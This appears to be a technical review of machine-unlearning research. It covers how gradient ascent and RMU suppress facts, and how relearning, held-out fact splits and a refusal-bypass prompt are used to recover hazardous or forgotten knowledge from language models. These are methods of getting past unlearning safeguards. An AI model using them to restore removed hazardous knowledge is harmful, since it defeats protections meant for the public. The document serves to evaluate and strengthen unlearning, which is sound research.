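Developers who make a model unlearn a fact want it to behave as if it had been trained on the retain set alone. Pretraining a large language model again without the forget set costs too much, so they train the existing model a little further to remove the unwanted knowledge.

### How unlearning lowers accuracy

In ordinary training, the loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and each update lowers this loss. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set instead. Developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set, so the updates lower this total:

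total loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

The number α sets how strongly the updates protect the retain set. When p falls from 50% to 1%, the loss on the token rises from 0.7 to 4.6, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Nothing in the formula stops the updates once the model can no longer produce the fact, so a long run of gradient ascent can ruin its other abilities.

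Representation misdirection, or RMU, changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. For text on the unwanted subject, training pushes the activations in some layers towards a random target, so the later layers receive input that they can't turn into an answer. For other text, training keeps the activations close to their original values.

Both methods can lower accuracy without removing the link between a subject and its answer. Xu, Yue and colleagues point out in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026) that a small change to the last layers can sharply reduce the probability of the right answer while leaving the computations in earlier layers almost unchanged. The common shift in Palit and colleagues' experiments similarly hid facts, though unintentionally.

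Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by what is left in the weights. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning removes the year, the weights should be no different from those of a model that had learned 1949 and then unlearned it, apart from the randomness of training. With θ for the original weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the correct answer, the condition is

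I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity narrows down the other. A model can answer every question about the organization wrongly and still not meet this condition. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

### Relearning time as a test of removal

Researchers first used relearning time to test whether information had been removed from image classifiers. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work by Golatkar et al., Tarun et al., and Lynch et al. that used relearning time or a variant, accuracy after retraining on a limited number of examples.

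Golatkar and colleagues' *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) shows why accuracy alone was not enough. In one experiment, they used several methods to remove a whole class from an image classifier and compared the results with a classifier retrained without that class. The retrained classifier got every image of the class wrong, and the classifiers produced by four of the methods got between 99.7% and 100% wrong. These scores barely distinguished the methods, and the paper also plotted how many epochs each classifier took to relearn the class.

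Another experiment removed only 100 images. A classifier retrained without them misclassified 29%, so it still recognised most of them from what it had learned on other images. One method made the classifier fail on all 100, but the aim is to match a model that never saw the data, and such a model will often get some of the answers right.

Tarun and colleagues used relearning as a test in 2023, the year the Anamnesis Index was introduced. In 2024, Lynch and colleagues included relearning in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, which tested a language model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Deeb and Roger report that Lynch and colleagues recovered information from this model in several ways, including by simply changing the format of the questions.

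### Accuracy that fell to zero and came back

Xu and colleagues used relearning to compare unlearning methods on a larger scale, mainly with two open models, Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B. For Yi-6B, the forget sets were scientific abstracts and program code. They applied unlearning to either one set or a sequence of up to 100 sets, as a company might if it received one deletion request after another. They then briefly retrained each model on no more text than they had used for unlearning.

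In one case, 100 rounds of gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.90% to 0. Xu and colleagues tried to bring the accuracy back in five ways:

| Attempt | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|
| Original model | 78.90% |
| After unlearning | 0.00% |
| Storing the weights at lower precision (quantisation) | 0.00% |
| Five solved examples from the forget set | 0.01% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.03% |
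| A standard prompt for bypassing refusals | 0.03% |
| Relearning | 78.21% |

An experimenter who had tried only the first four would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But the model also failed outside the forget set. At a slightly lower learning rate, gradient ascent cut accuracy on the forget set to 9.1% and on the retain set from 65.5% to 6.2%. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 39.6% to 0, and its score on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 73.1% to 19.6%, about what guessing would give. Relearning on the forget set brought the mathematics score back to 39.9% and the common-sense score to 70.2%. The forget set consisted of abstracts and code, so it is unlikely to have taught the model school mathematics. The retraining must have restored abilities that the weights still held, and some of the gain on the forget set probably came from this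 general recovery.

Xu and colleagues also varied the retraining text, starting from the model with zero accuracy. The table gives amounts as shares of the forget set's size.

| Amount of text | Text from the forget set | Text from the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

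Text from the forget set raised accuracy much faster, as Xu and colleagues expected. But unrelated text alone raised accuracy to 65.7%, even though it did not contain the forgotten abstracts. Either the model still stored them, or a repaired model can predict much of an abstract from general knowledge of English and science. The study couldn't distinguish these explanations because it had no baseline model that had never seen the abstracts. The forget sets were also running text, not individual facts, so the scores can't show whether any particular binding survived.

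### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues sort the results by two measurements. For any set of test material, they take the original model's accuracy and subtract the accuracy after unlearning, and separately the accuracy after relearning:

drop after unlearning = original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning

remaining drop = original accuracy − accuracy after relearning

Forgetting is catastrophic if unlearning causes a large drop on both the forget set and the retain set. It is reversible if the drop on the forget set is close to zero after relearning. In the case where the score fell to 0, the drop was 78.90 points after unlearning and 0.69 after relearning, so the forgetting was reversible. Ideal unlearning would be irreversible and non-catastrophic, permanently removing the chosen knowledge and leaving the rest intact.

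The table gives an example of each combination in Yi-6B, which started at 78.9% accuracy on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. The second figure in each pair is the accuracy after relearning.

| Type of forgetting | Unlearning method | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 rounds at a low learning rate | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
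| Reversible, non-catastrophic | Negative preference optimisation, a gentler relative of gradient ascent, six rounds | 71.6% → 71.2% | 59.4% → 59.4% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 rounds at a learning rate six times as high | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| Seemingly irreversible, non-catastrophic | Gradient ascent limited to the most influential weights, 50 rounds | 27.8% → 31.5% | 51.4% → 53.5% |

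Two of these labels are doubtful. Xu and colleagues give the six-round run as an example of mild, easily recoverable forgetting, but relearning didn't recover anything, and accuracy on the forget set remained more than seven points below the original. In the seemingly irreversible case, the model also lost 14 points on the retain set, and they retrained it only on unrelated text. They report that in their main experiments, retraining on even a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Whether forgetting appears irreversible therefore depends on how much and what kind of retraining the experimenter tries, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that exact thresholds between the types are hard to set.

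They therefore looked for a sign of reversibility that doesn't depend on relearning. They ran the original and unlearned models on the same text and recorded the activations in every layer. In each layer, they found the two directions along which the original model's activations varied most, and measured how far unlearning had moved the activations' average position along those directions. They averaged this distance over all layers to get the mean PCA distance, named after principal component analysis, the method that finds the directions.

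In Yi-6B, the distance predicted recovery well. After gradient ascent at two low learning rates, the distance was about 10 and 12, and relearning restored accuracy and reduced the distance to about 2 or less. At the highest learning rate, the distance was 133, and relearning reduced it only to 105 and left accuracy near 2%.

But models with similar distances can differ in how much accuracy they recover. An instruction-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights had a distance of 34 after gradient ascent and its accuracy did not recover, while Qwen3-14B had a distance of 40 and its accuracy recovered to 77%. Experimenters would have to run relearning tests on each new model to interpret its distances, so the measure can supplement the tests but not replace them.

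### Without a baseline, speed has no meaning

Relearning sometimes left the models better than before unlearning. After unlearning with a variant of negative preference optimisation and then relearning, Yi-6B scored 83.8% on the forget set, five points above its original score. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning can sharpen the features tied to the forgotten text. A simpler explanation is that the model learned from the relearning text, which in these runs was the forget set itself. Giving the original model the same extra training without unlearning it first could test this.

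This is an example of the main weakness that Deeb and Roger see in relearning tests. The experimenter can count the steps until accuracy returns, but without a reliable comparison, they cannot tell from the count whether the fact was still hidden in the model or had been lost and learned again.

Slow relearning is also ambiguous because, as Deeb and Roger note, some unlearning methods deliberately make later fine-tuning slower or harder. A model treated this way might need 200 steps to relearn a fact it still stores. An experimenter can check for this by teaching the same model a comparable new fact. If that also takes 200 steps, the delay isn't specific to the unlearned fact.

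Relearning time is enough for someone who only wants to know how easily another person could make the model useful again. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether retraining uncovers hidden facts or teaches them again. Deeb and Roger classify relearning time as this kind of measure. To measure what the weights still contain, they prefer to test the model on facts left out of the retraining.

### Classifiers that regain a class they never saw

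Image classifiers are small enough for researchers to train a proper baseline. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) compared classifiers treated with ten unlearning methods to classifiers retrained from scratch without the forgotten class, on three image datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes.

Dehghani and colleagues retrained the classifier without real pictures. A classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features, and a final layer assigns the features to a class. They generated random lists of numbers and fed them directly to the final layer. They kept the lists that it assigned to a remaining class with the most confidence, and labelled those with the least confidence as the forgotten class, because a list with low confidence lies near the border between classes, where the region of the forgotten class might once have been. Then they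 trained only the final layer on both groups and tested the classifier on real pictures of the forgotten class.

The classifiers retrained without the class started at 0% on it. After this test, they recognised on average 32.7% of its pictures in the smallest collection, 46.7% in the middle one and 39.4% in the largest. Results for individual classes ranged from 12.2% to 80%. Neither their training nor the test included a labelled picture of the class. They could tell many of the new pictures apart using what they had learned from the other classes.

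The table shows average accuracy on the forgotten class after the test for this baseline and four of the ten unlearning methods. Before the test, all of them averaged below 4%.

| Classifier | 10 classes | 100 classes | 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the class | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| Further training on the retain set only | 32.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| SCRUB | 33.2% | 75.0% | 35.8% |
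| DELETE | 95.2% | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2% | 97.1% | 44.2% |

In the smallest collection, the classifier that trained further on the retain set regained 32% of the pictures. The baseline, a classifier that never had the knowledge, did just as well, so this result does not suggest hidden knowledge. Bad Teacher, a method that makes the classifier imitate an untrained network on the forgotten class, reached 96.2%. This is far above the baseline and much harder to explain unless something was left over from the original training. In the largest collection, only two of the ten methods had a higher average than the baseline.

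Part of the recovery came at the expense of other classes. The baseline classifiers lost about 3 points on the remaining classes in the smallest collection and 6 to 8 in the others, since a wider region for the forgotten class takes in some pictures of its neighbours. Dehghani and colleagues therefore combine both effects in a relearning score:

relearning score = 2 × R × F / (R + F)

F is the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class, as a fraction, and R is 1 minus any loss of accuracy on the remaining classes. Each method's excess is its score minus the baseline's score for the same class, and only this excess counts as evidence of leftover knowledge. The main table reports the largest excess across the tested classes, which can make a method look worse than it usually is. In the largest collection, SalUn has an excess of 0.14 by this measure, although on average it regained only 22.8% of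 the pictures, compared with 39.4% for the baseline.

The baseline also depends on details of the test, such as how many classes are removed. When Dehghani and colleagues removed five classes at once from the 100-class dataset, the retrained classifier regained none of them in the same kind of test, so a baseline measured on one class would have been wrong for five.

A class such as "horse" is easy to relearn because it shares many features with other animals, but an organization's founding year can't be worked out from other founding years. A language model should therefore benefit less from general knowledge when it relearns a single arbitrary fact than these classifiers did when they relearned a whole class. The benefit could still be large for broad subjects. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, for example, an English-only model learned French faster than a random network did.

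### Relearning that repairs a damaged model

If unlearning has damaged a language model, a matched new fact may not be a good baseline either, because retraining can improve everything the model does. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) tested for this kind of damage in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They applied 12 unlearning methods to four language models, targeting a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and then gave the models from 11 of the methods the same brief retraining. The questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. They also tested the models on general questions outside the forgotten subjects.

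The table shows the overall scores for four of the methods on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. Before unlearning, the model answered 65.7% of the general questions correctly.

| Unlearning method | General accuracy after unlearning | General accuracy after relearning | Gain on the forget set, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 65.7% | 66.5% | 0.3 |
| RMU | 64.7% | 64.6% | 27.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | 61.4% | 64.6% | 30.2 |
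| Gradient ascent | 26.8% | 28.7% | 0.0 |

ATU and gradient ascent both show almost no gain, for opposite reasons. ATU had hardly changed the model, so there was little to recover. Gradient ascent had damaged the model so badly that it answered general questions little better than chance, and the brief retraining didn't repair it. If the experimenter looked only at the gain, both would seem to resist relearning.

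Ataee and Triantafillou distinguish the two cases by measuring how strongly each weight affects the model's errors on a given text, before and after unlearning. On general text from Wikipedia, gradient ascent changed this pattern by 15.3%, and ATU and RMU each changed it by 0.2%. RMU changed it by 7% on the target text, while ATU barely changed it on either text. Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that the measure locates the change but doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone.

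With Zephyr, another open model, gradient ascent lowered general accuracy from 60.4% to 26.3%, but in this case the forget-set score rose by 16.5 points after relearning. The unlearned model answered almost every question at chance, so it had lost much more than the target subject. Retraining that restores its general ability to answer questions will also raise its forget-set score, and much of the gain may come from this repair.

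Adaptive RMU on Llama shows a milder version of the same problem. During relearning, its general accuracy rose by three points, while its accuracy on neighbouring subjects that unlearning was meant to preserve rose from 47.5% to 77.5% on one question set and from 30% to 75% on another. These sets are small, so the figures are rough. Even so, unlearning had damaged knowledge outside the target, and retraining on the target restored it.

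RMU on Llama is the clearest of these cases because the forget-set score rose by 27.4 points while general accuracy stayed the same, so the gain didn't come from a general improvement in the model. But the retraining used material from the forget set, so the overall score doesn't separate knowledge already in the weights from knowledge the model learned during retraining.

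## Training on some facts and testing others

Retraining a model on a forgotten fact gives it the answer, so a correct reply afterwards may come from the retraining. An experimenter can avoid this by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others. If the tested facts can't be worked out from the retrained ones, any accuracy above guessing must come from what the weights already stored. In a small case of this in the ontology study, the model began to state 22 codes that were not in its training data. Deeb and Roger turned the idea into a test for unlearned models.

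### Splitting the forget set

By Deeb and Roger's definition, a model has lost a fact when its weights carry no information about the answer. Nobody can calculate that quantity for a model with billions of weights, so they estimate it from what an attacker can recover. They split the forget set at random into a training set, T, and a validation set, V, and the developer unlearns both. The attacker gets the unlearned model and the facts in T, and tries to make the model state the facts in V. The best unlearning method is the one that holds up against the strongest attack:

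best method = the method with the lowest value of [the highest average accuracy on V that any attack achieves]

If accuracy on V is well above guessing, the weights still hold the answers, because T cannot supply them. Accuracy near guessing is weaker evidence that the answers are gone, because an untried attack might have done better.

Deeb and Roger's attack retrains the model on T. The developer unlearned T and V together, so a single change to the weights may be hiding both, like the common shift that Palit and colleagues found. Training the model to state the facts in T may then undo that change for V as well. In an ordinary relearning test, longer training makes a correct answer weaker evidence that the model still stored the fact, because the model may have learned it from that training. Here the attacker can train for much longer without teaching the model any of the facts in V.

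The design requires facts where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others. Deeb and Roger used three collections of facts that Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, had learned in pretraining. One consists of 20th-century events and their years, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975. Another comes from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, which they sorted into ten subject groups that have little in common with one another. The third is a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, which they cut from 3,260 questions to 785 by removing near-duplicates. They divided each collection into five splits of 157 questions, four for T and one for V. Unlearning used the facts written as plain sentences, while retraining and testing used four-option multiple-choice questions.

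### How much came back

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods. Two were RMU and gradient ascent with protection for the retain set. In the third, they trained the model on sentences that stated wrong answers. They adjusted each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. RMU and gradient ascent greatly lowered accuracy on the forget set, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. They then measured:

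recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T

The original model goes through the same retraining because practice with the question format could raise its score too.

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three collections, so most of the unlearned facts were still in the weights. The rate somewhat overstates how many, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. For example, if the original model scores 80% and the retrained one 70.4%, the recovery rate is 88%, but subtracting 25 points from each score to account for guessing lowers it to 45.4 / 55, or about 83%. Deeb and Roger also tried several learning rates and reported the best result, which may raise the scores a little, and they put the sampling error at up to 5.5 points. These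 effects are far too small to explain a recovery rate of 88%.

The unlearning methods might have left facts behind because the developers were trying to preserve accuracy on the retain set. To check, Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical events at increasing strengths. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on the retain set to 25%, the model recovered most of the years after retraining on T.

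### Birthdays that the model learned late

A fourth collection pairs randomly generated names with random years of birth, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965." These facts can't have been in any model's pretraining data, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned Llama on them. They could also use a model that had never learned any of the birthdays as a baseline. After training on the birthdays in T, it reached at most 31.2% accuracy on those in V. Guessing gives 25%, and choosing the best of several runs would account for some of the difference, so the birthdays in T gave little or no help with the others.

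The recovery rate for birthdays was still high after unlearning with RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that rate means an accuracy of at most about 35%, hardly better than that of the model that had never learned them. These two methods either removed most of the birthdays or hid them in a way that retraining on T did not undo.

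The birthdays are also the only collection with a never-exposed baseline, so the high recovery elsewhere could have another explanation. Facts from pretraining may be correlated, so relearning some of them could help a model guess the rest. But recovery was about the same for all three pretrained collections. If correlation were the main cause, recovery should be higher where the facts are more closely related, rising from the birthdays to the historical events, the hazardous-knowledge questions and then MMLU. The exact year of an event also seems hard to infer from the years of other events. The similar recovery rates aren't conclusive, because rates near 100% leave little room for differences to show. Testing a model pretrained without the events would settle the question.

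Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that later training can easily reverse. If so, a fact taught by fine-tuning would be easier to remove than one learned in pretraining. Several unlearning benchmarks use invented facts that researchers teach by fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on ordinary knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that they tested only one set of such facts.

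An error in an earlier version of Deeb and Roger's paper shows how sensitive the test is to overlap between facts. A few names in the birthday collection appeared more than once with different years, and retraining on T recovered the birthdays after unlearning. When a reviewer asked about repeated names, they replaced the duplicates, and most of the recovery disappeared for models unlearned with gradient ascent or training on wrong answers.

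### Facts hidden on purpose

Retraining on T should work best when the model hides all the forgotten facts in the same way. It might fail if the model hid the birthdays of some people but still stated those of others. To build such a model, Deeb and Roger froze the second half of Llama's layers and taught it the birthdays of invented people until it got 98% right, so the new facts had to be in the first half. They then froze the first half and ran the unlearning on the second, so the unlearning could block access to the facts but not remove them. The retain set was the birthdays of other invented people, which pushed the model to hide facts person by person.

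Finding settings that worked was hard and took many attempts. The best model answered 35% of the forgotten birthdays correctly and 82% of the retained ones. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays in V to 83%. The test therefore detected facts that were certainly present, although accuracy stayed below the original 98%. Deeb and Roger say it is unclear whether the result applies to facts that a model hides in more natural ways.

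Deeb and Roger concede several other limits. The test can't prove removal, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, and retraining on T would then leave V hidden. It takes more computation than an ordinary accuracy test, since the experimenter has to fine-tune the model with many settings. Collections of independent facts are hard to build, and the test doesn't suit general skills such as programming, where practice on one task helps with the next. A developer may also not need removal, if making the facts hard enough to reach would be safe. But they note that people tend to overestimate how well a model resists attempts to reach hidden facts.

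### Forgotten pictures that return without practice

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025, revised January 2026) made small image classifiers forget particular training pictures. Because the classifiers were small, the team could compare them with a baseline trained on everything else, which is missing for Llama's pretrained facts. The baseline still recognises most ordinary aeroplanes, so typical pictures are easy to forget, and relearning them doesn't show whether the classifier still stored them. The team therefore chose 500 unusual pictures from the 5,000 aeroplanes in a standard collection. The baseline recognised slightly under half of them.

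Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the 500 pictures to around the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then continued training on the retained pictures alone. For SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers (which disrupts a network's internal representations), accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. The classifier that had never seen them stayed at about 50% after the same training, so the extra accuracy must have come from traces of the original pictures.

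The experiment also shows how reteaching can happen. When the team added 100 of the forgotten aeroplanes to the retraining data, the never-exposed classifier got better at the remaining forgotten aeroplanes, because they all belonged to one class. When the forgotten pictures came from every class, its accuracy on the rest did not rise. Comparing with the baseline removes this effect, but an experimenter without a baseline could mistake it for recovery.

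Training on new pictures of the same kinds restored less performance on the forgotten pictures than training on the retained ones did, especially when the team included few or no forgotten pictures in the training set. Training on the retained pictures may pull the weights back towards their old values, as it did in Hinton and Plaut's network.

Two measurements on the weights helped to predict which methods would resist relearning. One is the distance between the original and unlearned networks:

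distance = √(sum over all weights of (original weight − unlearned weight)²)

SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers moved the weights only a little. Methods that moved them further generally resisted better. The other measurement, linear mode connectivity, looks at networks along the straight line between the two sets of weights:

mixed weights = (1 − m) × original + m × unlearned

As m went from 0 to 1, accuracy collapsed in the middle between the original classifier and the one retrained from scratch, but stayed high throughout between the original and SCRUB's. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods to move the weights away from the original. Adding random noise to every weight and retraining on the retained pictures worked well, as did directly rewarding distance from the original. A method that created the collapse but left the weights nearby worked less well, so distance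 predicted how well a method worked better than the collapse did.

The most resistant classifiers also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. A large distance therefore doesn't prove clean removal, because damage also moves weights. Siddiqui and colleagues' networks are also far smaller than language models. Lowering the precision of their weights did not bring forgotten pictures back, although others have found that it can bring back forgotten information in language models.

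### What the retraining text has to have in common

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, studied benign relearning, which is retraining on text that contains none of the tested answers. They made Phi-1.5, a small open model, unlearn ten authors from a collection of invented ones. The retraining text left out one book by each author, and they tested whether the model would name it. For example, the model might read that an author wrote *Promise by the Seine* and have to supply *Le Petit Sultan*. After light unlearning, the model named the missing title in more than 70% of cases. It named fewer titles after more unlearning, and its success rate also fell when retraining went past 40 steps.

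In a similar test, they trained Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books, then trained it on excerpts that did not contain "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model again named Hermione Granger.

To see why this happens, Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 to memorise long lists of common first names, in which "Anthony Mark" appeared as a pair. They made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, then retrained it on the beginnings of the lists, up to "Anthony" and stopping just before "Mark". The table shows how often the model produced the pair in 100 new lists.

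| Steps of retraining | Pair occurred once in the original lists | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning had lowered the probability of each name, but the link from one name to the next had survived. As retraining made "Anthony" more probable, "Mark" became more probable too. The pair returned only if the model had seen it several times, so a weakly learned fact may fail to return even though it left some trace. How often the pair returned also depended on the retraining text. English lists ending in "Anthony" restored it every time, lists of women's names 20% of the time, and gibberish 9%.

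Hu and colleagues concluded that retraining recovers more when the text is more closely related to the forgotten material. BLUR, a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, seemed to support this by ranking retraining texts by topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found two faults in that comparison. The texts on the forgotten topic were longer, so one pass through them gave the model more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a measurement at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave every text the same number of updates and recorded the best score, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even meaningless Latin filler did about as well as text about the characters.

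Yoon and colleagues then separated topic from wording, using the invented authors and a Llama 2 model. The forgotten facts were the authors' full names, and each question gave the place and date of an author's birth. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained full-name questions about different authors. They measured how alike two sentences are by counting the single-character edits that turn one into the other:

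similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer sentence)

The questions about other authors had an average wording similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten questions, compared with 0.23 for those about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on the questions about other authors brought forgotten names back, while many updates on the questions about the same authors did not. Yoon and colleagues found the same ordering with two other unlearning methods. Many of the questions about the same authors contained the forgotten name, since the model had to say where that person was born. Seeing the name was not enough to make the model produce it in reply to a description. A model that had lost the names would be unlikely to guess one like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti in full, so their return is good evidence that the model still stored them, even without a comparison to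 a model that never saw them.

They argue that unlearning mostly suppresses the wording of answers. An answer begins with a phrase such as "The full name of the author is", which occurs in many answers, and ends with a name that occurs in few. As unlearning continued, the model's error grew faster on the shared phrase than on the names. Training on similarly worded questions restores the phrase, and the model then produces the name. Similarly, Jang and colleagues found that one direction in the hidden state determined whether a model could answer a given form of request.

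To test the explanation, Yoon and colleagues had another model rewrite the questions to be forgotten in many forms before unlearning. The errors on the shared phrases and the names then grew about equally, and after 50 steps of unlearning, retraining recovered none of the names. The model also scored higher on the retained authors, averaging 0.31 instead of 0.16. The model may have lost the names, or retraining on one form of question may no longer have been enough to recover them.

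For a relearning test, the facts in T should therefore resemble those in V. Deeb and Roger's do, since both sets consist of multiple-choice questions in the same format. If an experimenter retrained a model on loosely related articles and it did not recover the facts in V, that would be weak evidence that the facts were gone.

### When the held-out facts stay away

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a reason why retraining on T usually works. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along the others. In Llama 3.1, they found that unlearning mainly changed the strong directions, which many texts share, and that retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. In a simplified mathematical model, they derive how much of a change retraining undoes:

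share undone ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² t)

Here σ² is the variance along the direction, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, retraining that undoes 90% of a change along the higher-variance direction undoes only about 2% of a change along the lower-variance one.

Xiao and colleagues used this to design an unlearning method that works mainly along weak directions, and then applied Deeb and Roger's test. On one hazardous-knowledge benchmark, retraining raised accuracy after ordinary RMU from 28.7% to 54.6%, close to the original 57.6%. After their method, which they combined with two existing techniques, retraining raised it only from 25.9% to 31.6%. But the formula describes how quickly retraining reverses a change, and a change that merely hides a fact could also be slow to reverse. A method designed to withstand retraining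 on T can therefore pass the test without removing anything.

The same uncertainty applies to the strongest resistance to relearning so far on harmless facts. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced JensUn, which trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions about the facts it should forget. Its loss has an upper limit, unlike that of gradient ascent, and the first updates are small, so the rest of the model suffers little damage. The paper tested JensUn on a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights, using 100 questions on five historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. A question counted as remembered if the model answered any of 15 paraphrases correctly, with or without solved examples about other facts in the prompt. The original model remembered 76% of the questions and the unlearned model 0%.

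The table shows the share of forgotten facts that models remembered after each kind of further training, none of which included the forgotten questions. Each method used 200 steps of unlearning, except in the last row.

| Unlearning method | Before further training | After unrelated text | After the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with protection for the retain set | 2% | 51% | 53% |
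| Refusal target with an ordinary loss | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

After 200 steps of unlearning with JensUn, almost a quarter of the facts still returned, so an experimenter who tested the method only with unrelated text would have overestimated its effectiveness.

In a harder test, Singh and colleagues retrained the model on the forgotten questions from two topics and tested it on the other three, which had 20 questions each. The model recalled 3 of the 60 held-out facts (5%) after 200 steps and 9 (15%) after 1,000. In a separate run, they made the model unlearn only the 20 Salem questions and retrained it on 2, 5 or 10 of them, and it recovered at most one of the others.

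If the original model knew the three topics as well as the whole set, it remembered about 46 of the 60 facts. The weights probably still held the nine that came back, although some may be lucky guesses, since the model had up to 30 attempts at each question and Singh and colleagues did not measure how many a never-exposed model would get. The other 37 or so may be gone, or they may be hidden topic by topic or fact by fact, which Deeb and Roger say their test could miss. The low score in the Salem run makes hiding by topic less likely, but not hiding by fact. The questions cover deliberately obscure events, and in the name-list experiment the links that did not return were the ones the model had seen least often. An experimenter could teach the model the 51 missing answers and compare how fast it learns them with how fast it learns the answers to matched questions that it never knew.

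### Rewarding right answers

Dormant facts that no one has tried to remove respond differently to training on other facts. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning in *Beyond Reasoning*. The model gives several answers to each training question, another model marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the better-than-average answers more probable. The model never sees the correct answer in the training text. The team told the models to answer without reasoning and removed every test question about the same fact as a training question.

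On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the three models improved by 13 to 16 points on the held-out questions, with Llama 3.1 going from 30% to 46%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers to the same training questions changed accuracy by −1 to +3 points, although it added 5 to 6 points on another collection. Fine-tuning on T therefore recovers unlearned facts much more readily than ordinary dormant ones. One likely reason is that unlearning hides many facts with a single change, while ordinary failures of recall have no single cause that a few hundred examples could reverse.

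Yang and colleagues also drew 128 answers per question before training, then checked which of the failed test questions the models got right afterward. Reinforcement learning repaired about 52% of the failures where 9 to 16 of the 128 samples had been right, and 6 to 13% of those where none had been right. Yang and colleagues take the repairs in the second group as a sign that some of those facts were stored but strongly suppressed. However, a fact that the model produces 1% of the time would be missing from all 128 samples about 28% of the time, so many of these repairs may involve facts that the model already produced, but rarely. The models also performed similarly before and after training when given 256 attempts, so most of the improvement came from making answers they could already produce more likely to come first.

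A right-or-wrong reward gives the model less information than a sentence containing the answer, but it can still teach the model a new fact. Suppose a training question asks for the home country of an obscure footballer, and the model doesn't know. It may guess many countries over many rounds of training, and when one happens to be right, the reward reinforces it. Questions that the models never answered correctly in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain on held-out questions. The rewards on these questions rose steadily during training, which Yang and colleagues interpret as the recovery of suppressed knowledge. However, reinforcing correct guesses would produce the same rise on the training questions themselves.

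The held-out questions are better evidence because the model received no reward on them. It could still have learned to guess better, for instance by favouring common answers. On SimpleQA, a set of hard questions that the models answered correctly only 4 to 5% of the time, no kind of training helped much. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models rarely earning rewards, but it would also happen if the models had never stored most of the answers. They did not test the models on made-up facts, such as the home countries of invented footballers. Because these facts could not have been in pretraining, questions about them would show how often the trained models guess correctly.

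## When a fact that was never stored is learned quickly

To test whether a model stores one particular fact, an experimenter often has to teach it the fact itself, because there are no related facts to hold out. The model may then learn the fact within a few updates even if it never stored it, because its other knowledge already makes the answer more likely.

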